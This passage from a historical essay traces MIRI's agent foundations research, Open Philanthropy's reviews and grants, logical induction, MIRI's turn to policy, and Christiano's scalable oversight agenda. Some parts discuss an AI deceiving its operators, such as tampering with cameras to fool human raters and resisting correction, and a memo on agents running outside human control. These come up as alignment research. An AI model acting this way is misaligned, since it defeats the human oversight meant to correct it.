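A third paper, on "inductive coherence", defined a standard for probabilities that improve as a program runs for longer. An advisor pointed out that the standard describes the probabilities a system will eventually reach, while a real system has to stop computing and act. A program could meet the standard and still assign certainty to something it had not proved, as long as it would correct the error given more time. A program that missed many patterns might still be safe if its probabilities reflected how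 uncertain it should be. This objection is more useful than the estimates of difficulty because it applies however clever the mathematics is.

Open Philanthropy reported that the advisors judged the whole sample to be roughly what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and thought a supervised student would have done a good deal more. They generally doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial to reducing the risk. They agreed most strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its conclusion about the agenda's relevance "particularly tentative", and some advisors thought versions of the research could be valuable if done well.

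### Why MIRI got $500,000

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. Because of the review, it gave $500,000 instead, though it thought one could argue for any annual figure from zero to $1.5 million.

Part of the reason was doubt about its own judgement. Christiano had thought about these questions for longer than the other advisors and was also the most optimistic about MIRI, so perhaps the others had missed something, though people who like a subject may also spend longer on it. Another reason was that the research might turn out to matter, and few other funders would have supported it.

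Most of Open Philanthropy's other reasons for the grant did not depend on the agenda's value. MIRI had described the alignment problem in detail when hardly anyone else was interested, had helped other researchers and organisations get started, and had given a lot of staff time to the review. In May 2016 it had also announced a second agenda closer to ordinary machine learning. Donors who took the grant as an endorsement of agent foundations misread it. To renew its support after two years, Open Philanthropy expected to need a stronger and more easily checked case for the agenda's relevance, good results from the machine learning work, or some other new benefit.

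### What could have counted against the agenda?

MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) includes forecasts that Soares had emailed before the reviews. He gave a 20% chance that an outside reviewer would call the inductive coherence paper "good", and 8% for the paper on long computations. Those forecasts held up well. He was less successful with the reflection paper, which he gave 10%. He had said he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws in it, but one reviewer reported several gaps in a proof. Soares conceded that it was "a bit lax", and a colleague posted clarifications.

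MIRI deserves credit for publishing forecasts like these, but they make the review harder to use. A bad review is evidence against progress only if it was more likely without progress than with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers would be unimpressed 80% of the time with progress and 90% of the time without it. A bad review then lowers the odds of progress by only a ninth, while an enthusiastic one doubles them. Anyone who accepted MIRI's account should therefore have discounted most of the criticism and paid close attention to any praise.

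Yudkowsky went further in an email that Soares published with the forecasts. He expected the techniques that would eventually go into a safe AI to have "very simple cores" that a reviewer would think obvious in hindsight, and he took difficult proofs as a sign that MIRI was still "flailing around". Ideas do often look obvious afterwards, but on this view outsiders can learn almost nothing from how hard a result was to get, and Open Philanthropy had made that difficulty one of the main things it asked reviewers about.

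Soares said he would have been very surprised if an advisor had understood exactly why MIRI cared about logical uncertainty, understood the inductive coherence paper, and still concluded that the paper had no bearing on the problem. None of the published reviews quite fits that description. The advisor who reviewed the paper on long computations went through several reasons for caring about logical uncertainty and decided that the paper did little for any of them. Soares agreed with much of this analysis but replied that it didn't get at the core of why he cared. Under his test, a review can count against MIRI only if MIRI agrees that the reviewer has understood.

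He also suggested that MIRI's record of solving problems, or failing to, would eventually be a fairer test. MIRI chose problems partly on mathematical intuitions that it could not explain, and a record would help people judge those intuitions. This is reasonable, though funders would have to pay for several years of work before they knew whether the intuitions were good.

Dewey's doubts were harder to discount than the paper reviews, because he remained unconvinced after the long discussions that MIRI said reviewers needed. Soares later took some of the blame. Halfway through the discussions, Dewey had written down what he thought Soares was telling him, and it differed greatly from what Soares thought he had said.

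### Dewey's 2017 assessment

Dewey set out his own view in 2017, concentrating on what MIRI called "highly reliable agent design", the part of the agenda devoted to describing ideal reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles. After many attempts to write down the case for this work, he settled on a simple version. People may be unable to correct a very capable AI once it is running. Its designers will make many mistakes if they lack a satisfying account of how it should reason, and even minor mistakes could be catastrophic. They should therefore work out that account first.

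He agreed with a good deal of this, including MIRI's complaints about existing theories such as AIXI. He mainly doubted whether a better theory of the same type would apply to the systems people build. AIXI and Solomonoff induction were already close to what MIRI hoped to produce, yet he could find no case where anyone had used a complete set of axioms like theirs to explain or fix a fault in a working AI system. He said attempts to do so would be very informative and were the most likely thing to raise his estimate.

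Dewey also counted it against the work that few AI researchers had taken it up, even though some prominent ones had become interested in other problems MIRI had raised, such as how to keep an AI open to correction. He admitted that this was imperfect evidence, because he thought MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy even though it had won over few professional philosophers.

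With both doubts included, he estimated a 20% or so chance that a mature version of the research would significantly help people build aligned AI, assuming little other alignment research took place. He lowered this to about 10% after accounting for the alternatives. The alternative he liked best was to train AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, so that a disastrous decision could only come from a series of steps that people had endorsed. Following Christiano, he argued that such a system would not need a perfect model of human wishes, because it could work out from even a vague one that the user does not want to be killed, and a system that is roughly right could ask about the rest.

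The percentages are rough judgements, and Dewey did not derive one from another. But they show that he and MIRI differed less about the theory's flaws than about how well everyone else's methods would work. Though sceptical, he thought a 10% chance justified funding MIRI at about its existing size, because few other people would do the research. He was ambivalent about expanding it.

Soares answered that the dangerous mistakes would look small when people made them. He gave the example of the C programming language, whose designers chose in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Programmers are still dealing with the resulting security holes. He also pointed to probability theory, which machine learning researchers do use to understand their methods. This second example answers Dewey's main doubt better, but it shows only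 that *some* basic theory is useful, and AIXI is much closer to what MIRI was writing.

### Logical induction

Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed the result in 2016 that later mattered most for funding, a partial solution to the agenda's problem of logical uncertainty.

In an imaginary market, people trade shares in digits of pi that are too far out for any quick program to calculate. A share pays $1 if its digit is a 7 and nothing otherwise, so its price serves as a probability. New digits come up every day, and a slow, reliable process eventually works out each one. If about one digit in ten is a 7 but shares keep selling for 30 cents, a trader can sell a share in each new digit, collect 30 cents every time and pay out $1 about one time in ten, for an average profit of 20 cents. If the trader limits the bets that are open at once, the possible loss stays limited while the profit grows forever.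 If shares sold for 4 cents, the trader would buy instead. The market can avoid losing money in this way only if its prices settle near 10 cents, which is where a sensible person would set them.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, extend this to every statement in a formal language. Their definition has three ingredients:

- A *deductive process* is a growing list of statements, which one can think of as the theorems proved so far.
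- A *market* is a computable sequence of prices, with a price between 0 and 1 for every statement on every day.
- A *trader* is a strategy for buying and selling that a program can work out quickly, in a time that grows no faster than some polynomial in the number of the day.

On any day, the proofs so far leave open many ways of assigning "true" and "false" to the remaining statements, and each way gives a value for the trader's holdings. The trader *exploits* the market if these values, across all days, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A market that no such trader can exploit is a logical inductor.

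To prevent paradoxes, Garrabrant and colleagues also require each trader's orders to change continuously with the price. Take the statement "the price of this statement is below 50 cents". At any price below 50 cents it is true and worth $1, so a trader should buy, and at 50 cents or more it is false and worthless, so a trader should sell. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling, no price would be stable. Because their orders change continuously, there is a price in between at which a trader does neither. Garrabrant and colleagues then build a logical inductor by combining the traders into one, adding more of them every day, and setting prices that the combined trader can't exploit.

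This method was clear progress because a computer can run it, unlike the earlier one by Hutter and colleagues. Logical inductors also come to trust their later beliefs more than their present ones, without the usual self-reference problems, and they learn to believe predictable families of theorems long before the theorems are proved. All these properties follow from one definition, and philosophers had been asking for several of them since at least 1950. By Kuhn's standard of solving what outsiders already wanted solved, this is MIRI's best result. Other theorists have built on it, and *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty.

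The algorithm has little to offer an engineer, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power and does not make decisions. Its guarantees hold in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes, so its prices on any particular day could be terrible. The advisor's objection to inductive coherence also applies here.

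### The $3.75 million grant

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The grant came to $1.25 million a year, a little less than the amount Open Philanthropy had rejected in 2016.

The main new evidence was one very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who cared about AI safety. The field and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors considered the reviewer outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

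One enthusiastic reviewer is weak evidence, because a funder that keeps asking good researchers will probably find one eventually. Open Philanthropy said it would not generally make such a grant on the basis of one such review alone, and its advisors were still sceptical on balance. But the review strengthened the case that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable, which matters more than the average opinion to a funder willing to back long shots. Giving weight to one positive review also fits MIRI's own account of reviews, in which praise is rare and therefore informative. However, Open Philanthropy had doubted both the quality of the work and its relevance, and its stated reasons for the new grant mainly concern quality. It had not obtained the easily checked case for relevance that it had asked for a year earlier.

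### Deconfusion and the rocket analogy

MIRI defended the relevance of its research most fully in a 2018 strategy update, published under Nate Soares's name, which also explained its new and mostly secret research programme. Soares (2018) defined "deconfusion" as making it possible to think about a topic without "continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". At ten, he could not think sensibly about infinity, and neither could the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty he could, because Georg Cantor and others had worked out better concepts and passed them on. Similarly, Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with observations and intuitions about electricity and magnetism, which James Clerk Maxwell later reduced to a few equations that anyone could learn.

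Yudkowsky made a similar point with a story about people who try to land a rocket on the Moon before anyone has discovered calculus or Newton's laws. However much they improve their engines, they don't yet understand what it would mean to aim the rocket at the Moon.

On this view, logical induction didn't need any users. Soares agreed that machine learning researchers were not using it, and said they were "not supposed to". He was excited because there was now a theory of how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical claims, which nobody had been able to write down a few years earlier.

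That before-and-after comparison is a fair test of deconfusion, and logical induction passes it, but it doesn't test safety. People can become less confused about a question that makes no difference to whether an AI is dangerous, and Soares acknowledged that MIRI had to defend the practical importance of its results mostly with abstract arguments. His historical examples are also all successes. Maxwell could fit his equations to the results of Faraday's experiments, while MIRI had far less to check its intuitions against. The rocket story assumes that intelligence has compact laws to discover, which is the point in dispute. If such laws exist, trying to align AI without them may well be hopeless, but the story gives no reason to think they exist.

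### Four different cases

Some of the argument had made no progress because people were defending and attacking different claims. Rice and Manheim (2022) separated four of these claims in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*.

- **Incidental utility.** The research teaches people something relevant to safety. Wei Dai, for example, argued that decision theory helps them foresee how an AI with a flawed decision procedure might fail. This is easy to accept, but it doesn't show that the money would do less good elsewhere. The research might also speed up AI more than it improves safety, which is one reason Dai gave for dropping decision theory.
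- **Deconfusion.** Researchers can't align AI until they are less confused about agency, even if no exact theory ever comes out of it. Richard Ngo objected that work on machine learning systems reduces confusion as well. Rohin Shah thought that loose insights lose their force when people have to build several further steps on top of them. MIRI's staff relied on this case most, and it is the hardest of the four to prove wrong.
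- **Precise specification.** An exact theory would let people build at least one advanced AI whose reasoning they understood. Abram Demski of MIRI expected this to be possible at some point. Christiano suspected that good reasoning is messy in its details, and Dewey that a practical system could not afford to follow such a theory. Logical induction offers the sceptics some support, since it is exact and nobody can afford to run it at a useful scale.
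- **Prediction.** The theory would let people take *any* agent, including a neural network that nobody understands, and predict roughly what it will do. This promises the most and is the easiest to test, because researchers could try it on existing models. Rice and Manheim found no one at MIRI who had argued for it, though John Wentworth, another safety researcher, had. Some critics, apparently including Dewey, had attributed it to MIRI anyway.

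Only the last three would make the agenda a top priority, and Rice and Manheim add that even these would do so only if research on making machine learning safe is unlikely to succeed. Dewey disagreed that it was unlikely to succeed, so MIRI could have won the argument about theory without persuading him.

### The 20-year judgement

The advisors agreed most strongly that MIRI's work would probably be of little use if deep learning produced transformative AI by about 2036. Ten years later, developers build the most capable systems by training large neural networks, and deep learning looks likely to produce transformative AI years before that date.

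This doesn't settle the dispute, because MIRI had hardly contested the forecast. Soares wrote in 2016 that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic. He thought he and the advisors agreed about how likely people were, by default, to have a principled understanding of the first smarter-than-human systems. He thought they disagreed because he was more pessimistic about aligning AI without that understanding, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI came first.

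His pessimism may yet prove right, and the success of deep learning is no reason to drop it. The hope has done badly, since neither logical induction nor anything else in the agenda drew developers away from neural networks. The 2018 update conceded that if deep learning was already close to human-level AI, most of the benefit would have to come from applying the work directly to deep learning systems. Dewey thought that unlikely. He gave the theory a chance of ever applying in large part because advanced AI might look quite different from the machine learning of 2017, so by his reasoning that chance should now be lower than 10%.

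## Why did MIRI end its research programmes?

In 2016 Open Philanthropy said that good results from MIRI's new machine learning agenda might persuade it to renew its support. The agenda produced hardly any, and its lead researcher stopped working on it within about a year. MIRI later abandoned a secret engineering programme in 2020 and, in 2024, the agent foundations work it had become known for.

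### The machine learning agenda

In about March 2016 Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher, decided that people working on safety should think more about machine learning. Around the same time, some other researchers had come to expect advanced AI sooner than before. She drew up a list of problems and wrote most of a paper about them, with help from Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch. In MIRI's *New paper*, the post that announced it, MIRI said it would spend about half of its research time on the new agenda. Taylor and her co-authors assumed that developers would build very capable systems with something like existing machine learning, and asked how they could do eight things:

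- **Ambiguity identification:** get a system to notice when its training examples leave a question open.
- **Human imitation:** train a system to copy a person doing a difficult task.
- **Informed oversight:** train a system to help its overseer judge what it has done.
- **Environmental goals:** give a system a goal about the world, not about what its sensors report.
- **Conservative concepts:** teach a system concepts that leave out the odd cases.
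- **Impact measures:** discourage side effects.
- **Mild optimisation:** get a system to stop once it has done the job well enough.
- **Averting instrumental incentives:** remove a system's default reasons to deceive its operators or compete for resources.

Suppose a cooking robot finds the fridge nearly empty and a cat in the kitchen. A robot that could identify ambiguity would ask whether cats are food, while one with conservative concepts would assume they aren't. MIRI hoped that a system with all eight features would deserve much more trust than a system with one. It also worked on all eight in case some turned out to be impossible to achieve.

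By October 2017 Taylor had posted a personal statement, *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* (AAMLS stands for the paper's title, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*). Her concrete ideas about ambiguity identification now looked like a dead end. She and her colleagues understood many of the other problems slightly better but were no closer to solving them.

Taylor thought the main reason was that the problems were very hard, and she blamed the way she had chosen them. She had listed problems that seemed important and "plausibly solveable". One of these, environmental goals, is the diamond problem in a machine learning setting. Everyone could see what was wrong with giving the system a reward signal, and people seem to do something different, so a better method presumably existed, but this didn't show what the method was. Taylor wasn't even sure that the problem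 had a recognisable mathematical statement. With logical uncertainty, by contrast, researchers could have a strong intuition that some method would work in the long run, even before anyone found logical induction.

Taylor concluded that a strong intuition that a problem is solvable is a better guide than a plausible argument. Even a wrong intuition usually has a definite model behind it, which the research then tests. This seems a sound way to get results, but a doubtful way to get *relevant* ones, because it favours problems like logical uncertainty, which Open Philanthropy's advisors had thought unlikely to matter. Taylor partly saw this herself. She described the machine learning agenda as "going for the throat" because it tried to solve the whole alignment problem, including what goal to give the system. Agent foundations may have progressed faster partly because it had put off that question.

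MIRI also did very little work on the agenda. Taylor was officially in charge of it but spent most of her time on other things, including the logical induction paper and the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano. She thought this was mostly the right choice, though she admitted that it had made the official story "somewhat misleading". The lack of progress is therefore poor evidence that progress was impossible. By her own account she strongly preferred theory, and the problems did not suit pure theory. At least one of them, informed oversight, became a major agenda at OpenAI and other groups. It is close to what Amodei, Olah and colleagues had called "scalable oversight" in a rival list of problems that year.

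### Replacing gradient descent

MIRI began its next programme in 2017, using ideas from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. By the end of that year, it had hired the first members of an engineering team and planned to double its research staff by the end of 2019.

The programme's most ambitious aim was to find a replacement for gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks. Gradient descent changes a network's numbers a little at a time, in whatever direction reduces its errors. It works on a very wide range of problems, but the developer doesn't choose what the network ends up aiming at. Nate Soares compared this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who enjoy ice cream and use birth control. He wanted a method as widely useful as gradient descent, though not necessarily as fast, that was designed from the start so that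 people could understand and direct it.

MIRI was also looking for parts of thinking that people could follow step by step, without going back to the hand-written rules of older AI. It wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language that requires every piece of a program to have a type, such as "number" or "list of numbers", and rejects programs whose types don't match. Soares offered recruits the clear feedback of "did my code type-check?" This was real feedback, and agent foundations had offered less of it, but a program can type-check without having anything to do with making AI safe.

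The 2018 strategy update was very confident. Fallenstein had started an earlier version of the work about three years before, when nobody knew whether her intuitions would work out. In the update, Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon", and some staff hoped it would eventually give them a way to work on every basic problem in alignment. Soares had also come across a solution to the original tiling agents problem while working on something else, and said a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually."

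### What the secrecy cost

In the same update, MIRI explained that outsiders would see very little of this because it had made its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Results stayed inside the organisation unless somebody decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety.

MIRI ended its research programmes partly because the work might help people build dangerous AI sooner. Soares contrasted interval arithmetic with probability theory. In interval arithmetic, a computer stores an upper and a lower bound for each number, so that rounding errors can't grow unnoticed. This makes calculations safer but not faster, and MIRI would happily have published something like it. Probability theory can't by itself recognise a cat in a photograph, but the people who invented machine learning relied on it. MIRI could not tell in advance which of the two its own results would resemble.

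Another reason was that several researchers had noticed themselves avoiding whole areas of thought because an idea there might turn out to be dangerous to share. They said they could think more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would get out. Soares also thought that explaining half-formed ideas took time and did little good, since readers kept misunderstanding why MIRI had written its papers.

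MIRI expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit, raise money, get useful criticism and help researchers elsewhere. Nate Soares called these drawbacks substantial but still expected the policy to speed up the research considerably.

Losing outside criticism was probably the worst of these. The 2016 reviewers had found faults in MIRI's papers, but nobody outside MIRI could review the engineering programme in the same way. Its staff had to rely largely on their own sense of how promising the work was, and in 2018 they felt it was extremely promising.

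Demski, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI until 2024, came to think that secrecy had slowed the research down. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he wrote that secret work lacks the feedback loops of public work, and noted that some people at MIRI disagreed. He had also never been sure how the secret work was supposed to help. If the researchers found something good enough, "something would happen", but he didn't know what.

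MIRI's fear of speeding up AI was reasonable if its ideas were as powerful as it hoped. But it could have shown the work to a few trusted critics without publishing it, and the 2018 update described no standing arrangement for doing so. Money was not a problem, since Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020, when outsiders could see almost nothing of its largest programme.

### "Largely failed"

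In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress", along with disappointment at the concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work (MIRI, 2020). He did not know whether this was because MIRI had carried it out badly, because the subject was inherently difficult, or because the underlying theory was wrong.

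The reason the research failed matters to other researchers. If MIRI had carried out good ideas badly, another team could try them again. If the subject was very hard, the work might have needed decades. If the theory was wrong, others needed a warning. Soares could not say which was true, and because the update contained no technical details, nobody outside MIRI could work it out. MIRI had spent three years and a good deal of money on research that taught the rest of the field almost nothing. This seems a greater loss than the failure itself, since most ambitious research fails.

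MIRI deserves credit for announcing the end of its research programmes. Nobody outside MIRI knew enough to force the admission, and donors had just given generously. MIRI also delayed its usual winter fundraiser until it had a better idea of what donors would be funding.

MIRI ended the programmes partly because Soares thought the work was going too slowly, given how hard alignment looked and how soon someone might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. He argued that it was better to give up and try something with a real chance of affecting the first such systems. By this standard, a programme can fail even if all its ideas are correct. But Soares didn't say when he expected AGI or what rate of progress would have been fast enough, so readers can't check whether the work was too slow.

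The pandemic may have brought the decision forward. MIRI had moved many of its researchers out of Berkeley to live and work together in quieter places, and found that they tested ideas sooner and changed direction more often. It said the biggest of these changes was dropping the 2017 programme.

Some of the staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others looked for something new. Many of them, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory. Even after losing faith in their own programme, MIRI's leaders remained "quite pessimistic" about most of the proposals they had seen from others.

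### The turn to politics

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan, and in 2023 it decided to prioritise policy and public communication. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained in the *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024) that MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and had gained some hope that governments might stop the race to build smarter-than-human AI.

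OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected. In the autumn of 2023 MIRI polled most of its researchers on when AGI would arrive, and the median answer was nine years, though one researcher said 52. The public had also been more receptive than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* calling for a worldwide halt was the magazine's most-visited page for a week. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a US Senate forum by asking the guests, including Bourgon, how likely they thought doomsday was.

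Bourgon thought policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but that everything else was even less likely to. The shift to policy reversed MIRI's decision in 2013 to give up most of its outreach and concentrate on mathematics. In 2018 MIRI still believed that its comparative advantage was in research.

Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research (MIRI, *April 2024 Newsletter*, 2024), recorded her disagreement in a footnote to the strategy update. She accepted a short-term push on policy, but thought research was MIRI's greater advantage over the medium to long term. She wanted more experimental staff and technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards based on sound measurements. She thought agent foundations could supply some of the theory. She also expected more from persuading AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from "substantial regulatory success"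 in the next one to three years.

Almost three years later, governments have not agreed to the halt that MIRI wants, so her caution about regulation looks justified. But the idea of slowing down has become much more respectable, though nobody can say how much of that is due to MIRI. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), a June newsletter, quotes Anthropic as saying it would be good for the world to have the option of a temporary pause.

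### The end of agent foundations at MIRI

The agent foundations team stayed the same size through the years of searching, and MIRI did not try to expand it. In June 2024 MIRI announced that the team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team but had grown steadily more doubtful that this kind of work would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the researchers a new focus, or letting them run an independent group that used MIRI's legal status and raised its own money, but decided against both.

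MIRI blamed a lack of time for ending the research. Earlier, Taylor had blamed her choice of problems, and in 2020 Soares had not known what to blame. MIRI's leaders had moved towards the view of Open Philanthropy's advisors, who had doubted that the research would help if deep learning succeeded soon. Unlike the advisors, they had hardly any other technical approaches to recommend. MIRI called the team's work "stellar" and was not short of money. In a status report at the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) expected to have $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years.

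Readers soon objected to this reason in the comments under MIRI's newsletter on LessWrong. One asked what a pause in AI development would be for, if not to do this kind of research. A successful pause would remove the deadline that makes slow research useless. Another commenter argued for maximising the length of the delay multiplied by the rate of progress on alignment, and said that a delay with no research would therefore achieve very little.

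A MIRI employee answered that the organisation was still open to alignment projects, including ones that would be useful only after a pause, but that its leaders "didn't have enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations in particular", though they thought it was good that the work existed. This explains more than the official account, because it means the leaders had doubts about the research itself as well as about the time left. It doesn't explain why MIRI refused to let the team use its legal status, which would have required much less confidence in the research.

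According to another footnote in the strategy update, Soares and Yudkowsky thought that people at today's level of intelligence should not attempt technical alignment at all. They wanted humanity to use a pause to make smarter people, for instance by copying human minds into computers, and leave the problem to them. The first commenter had anticipated this, and replied that the smarter people would surely want as much earlier work as possible to start from. That seems right, unless the earlier work is so confused that it would only mislead them.

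Others thought MIRI had given up too early. One commenter under the strategy update estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, and argued that so few failures are little evidence of whether the problem is solvable. The commenter added that conceptual progress can be sudden, as it was for Newton, Darwin and Einstein. Those examples are weak because they leave out the people who waited for a sudden insight and never had one. The small number of attempts is a better argument, and it is hard for MIRI to answer because MIRI had produced logical induction within about two years of its 2014 agenda. Its researchers had a median of nine years left, according to their own poll, which was enough time for several more attempts of that length.

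### Where the people and the ideas went

Demski lost about half a year of research to the decision and the job hunt that followed. In August 2024 he was asking readers for monthly donations and planned to continue much the same work in public. His main project was still tiling, which he now described as finding out when one intelligence can trust another. He hoped to cover people trusting AI systems as well as AI systems trusting their successors. His 2025 paper with Hsia and Rapoport came from this programme, so research on tiling continued after MIRI had lost interest in it.

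One outsider drafted an open letter against MIRI's decision, arguing that somebody should keep the research ready for a time when AI could speed it up. After talking to the agent foundations team, this person decided that the researchers would be better off with their own budget than inside an organisation that had no hope for their work. The outsider spent several weeks trying to find the team a new legal home, but the researchers had not agreed on a leader or a shared agenda, and the most likely arrangement was an umbrella organisation for individuals. Independent researchers and small groups such as Dovetail now continue agent foundations research.

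Other former staff had already moved towards machine learning. Buck Shlegeris, who handled recruiting for the engineering programme, went on to help run Redwood Research. Evan Hubinger, who compared 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI in 2020, now works at Anthropic.

The ideas that survived are mostly the ones MIRI published. In the year that the secret programme failed, MIRI picked out two pieces of public work as its most interesting:

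- Garrabrant's *Cartesian frames* is a way of describing agents that doesn't start by assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. The boundary depends instead on how one chooses to divide up a situation. This helps with questions such as when one part of an agent counts as an agent itself.
- *Infra-Bayesianism*, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, deals with a reasoner that may not have the truth among its hypotheses. Ordinary Bayesian methods usually assume that it does, which is unrealistic for an agent much smaller than the world it is reasoning about. Kosoy hoped to use the framework to apply learning theory, the mathematics of what a system can learn from data, to problems that had seemed out of its reach.

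Neither is obviously useful to a company training a language model today. But other theorists can read them, find mistakes and build on them, which they can't do with anything MIRI wrote in Haskell.

### What MIRI does now

MIRI is now mainly a campaigning and policy organisation. Yudkowsky and Soares published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in 2025, and that December about seven people at MIRI, including the two of them, worked on communications (MIRI, 2025). A separate team works on how governments could enforce a halt. In 2026 MIRI started a news channel, AI StopWatch, and asked its supporters to lobby their political representatives. Its most recent posts include a memo arguing that AI agents may soon be able to keep themselves running outside human control, and a collection of statements by Chinese officials and other prominent figures that suggest China would be willing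 to cooperate on governing AI.

Donors have supported the change. MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser brought in $3.4 million, including matching funds, against a target of $6 million. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million, and another $10 million came from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune had paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), the new money roughly tripled its reserves.

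Soares, now MIRI's president, is still pessimistic. He thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left, according to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026).

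## What became of the plans to scale up human oversight?

Paul Christiano, the most optimistic of the four advisors in Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI, had his own agenda. He wanted people to keep judging what AI systems do, with help from AI once the work became too hard for them to judge alone. Researchers now call this scalable oversight. Unlike MIRI, Christiano assumed that ordinary machine learning would produce these systems.

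### Why Christiano started from machine learning

In November 2016 he argued that alignment research should concentrate on "prosaic" AGI, which could do what people do without relying on any new idea about how intelligence works. He thought developers had a more than 10% chance of building it, and a higher chance if AGI came soon. He also thought early research would matter most in that case, and guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as valuable if powerful AI arrived within 15 years as if it arrived later.

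One objection was that nobody yet knew in detail what such systems would look like. Christiano replied that this uncertainty was a real disadvantage but didn't justify waiting. Suppose developers might use any of several designs, and the most likely one has a one in four chance. Researchers who prepare for that design will be right a quarter of the time, so knowing the design in advance could make their work at most four times as productive.

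Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that nobody could align prosaic AGI. Christiano replied that it is very hard to be sure a problem has no solution, because that means ruling out every possible attempt. If the skeptics were right, the world needed to know, since developers would then have to agree not to build such systems.

Christiano's bet on machine learning turned out much better than MIRI's hope of changing which kind of AI came first. The bet's success made his work relevant, but it didn't show that any of his methods would succeed.

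### Propose a method, then break it

Christiano works by proposing a training method and then looking for a plausible story in which it produces an AI that deceives people and resists correction. If he finds one, he repairs the method or drops it. The story doesn't have to be likely. He gave an example of how this goes:

- People watch an AI's predicted video of what each plan would lead to, and they score the plans. But the AI could find a plan that tampers with the cameras, and people would give the fake video a high score.
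- Developers therefore give people AI assistants that point out what they have missed. But the AI may know about things that no camera shows, such as what code a computer is running, because it learned them from more video than any assistant could work through.
- Developers therefore look for a model of the world that people can understand. But the best predictions might come from a model of individual atoms, which would tell people nothing about whether anyone had hacked the cameras.

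Christiano noticed that the last story contradicted itself, because a computer can't simulate in full detail a world that contains the computer. He then found a more modest version that seemed to work, so the objection still held.

Inventing a story is much quicker than running an experiment, and the method lets researchers work before they know what future AI will be like. In 2021 Christiano gave himself a 25–50% chance of finding an approach he could not break in this way. The method's weakness is that whether a story is "plausible" is a matter of judgment. A computer scientist who says an algorithm fails on some network can write the network down, but a story about the world always leaves things out, and people have to decide whether the gaps matter. Even so, Christiano had a rule for when to give up on a proposal, which MIRI's agenda never really had.

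### Amplification and distillation

Christiano's first detailed proposal was to build a strong overseer out of many small pieces of human judgement. Suppose a family of four wants to know whether driving to the coast is cheaper than taking the train.

1. A person answers many small questions that take a minute or two each, such as what 30 litres of petrol cost. Developers train a model to imitate these answers.
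2. The person receives the family's question and splits it into three: what the petrol would cost, what parking would cost, and what four train tickets would cost. Copies of the model answer £42, £15 and £96. The person adds the first two and replies that driving is cheaper, at £57. This step is *amplification*, because the person and the copies together can answer a harder question than either could alone.
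3. Developers train a second model to give that final answer directly, without the intermediate steps. This is *distillation*.
4. The person takes on a harder question, such as which of three holidays the family can afford, and gives the parts to copies of the second model. Developers distil the result into a third model, and so on.

Beth Barnes, who worked on these ideas with Christiano, described the models on the podcast AXRP (2021) as imitating ever deeper trees of people who hand subtasks to one another. If everyone splits a question into three, a tree ten levels deep ends in 59,049 small questions. The final model would answer as the whole tree would, although nobody in it had worked for more than a few minutes.

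The plan depends on people being able to split important questions into parts that someone else can answer without seeing the whole. Researchers call this *factored cognition*. It works for travel costs, but it is much less clear that anyone could judge a novel or a new scientific theory this way. Each distillation also has to be accurate, because the next model learns to repeat its mistakes.

### Ought's experiments

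Ought tested factored cognition with people in place of the AI. At first, participants split up a task and did the parts separately. During 2019 Ought switched to having them split up the *evaluation* of an expert's work, which is closer to what an overseer does. Judges could read only 650 characters. By that October, more than 60 participants were putting in over 150 hours a week. Ought also tried using language models to do the splitting, and reached 30% accuracy on a set of complex questions about web pages.

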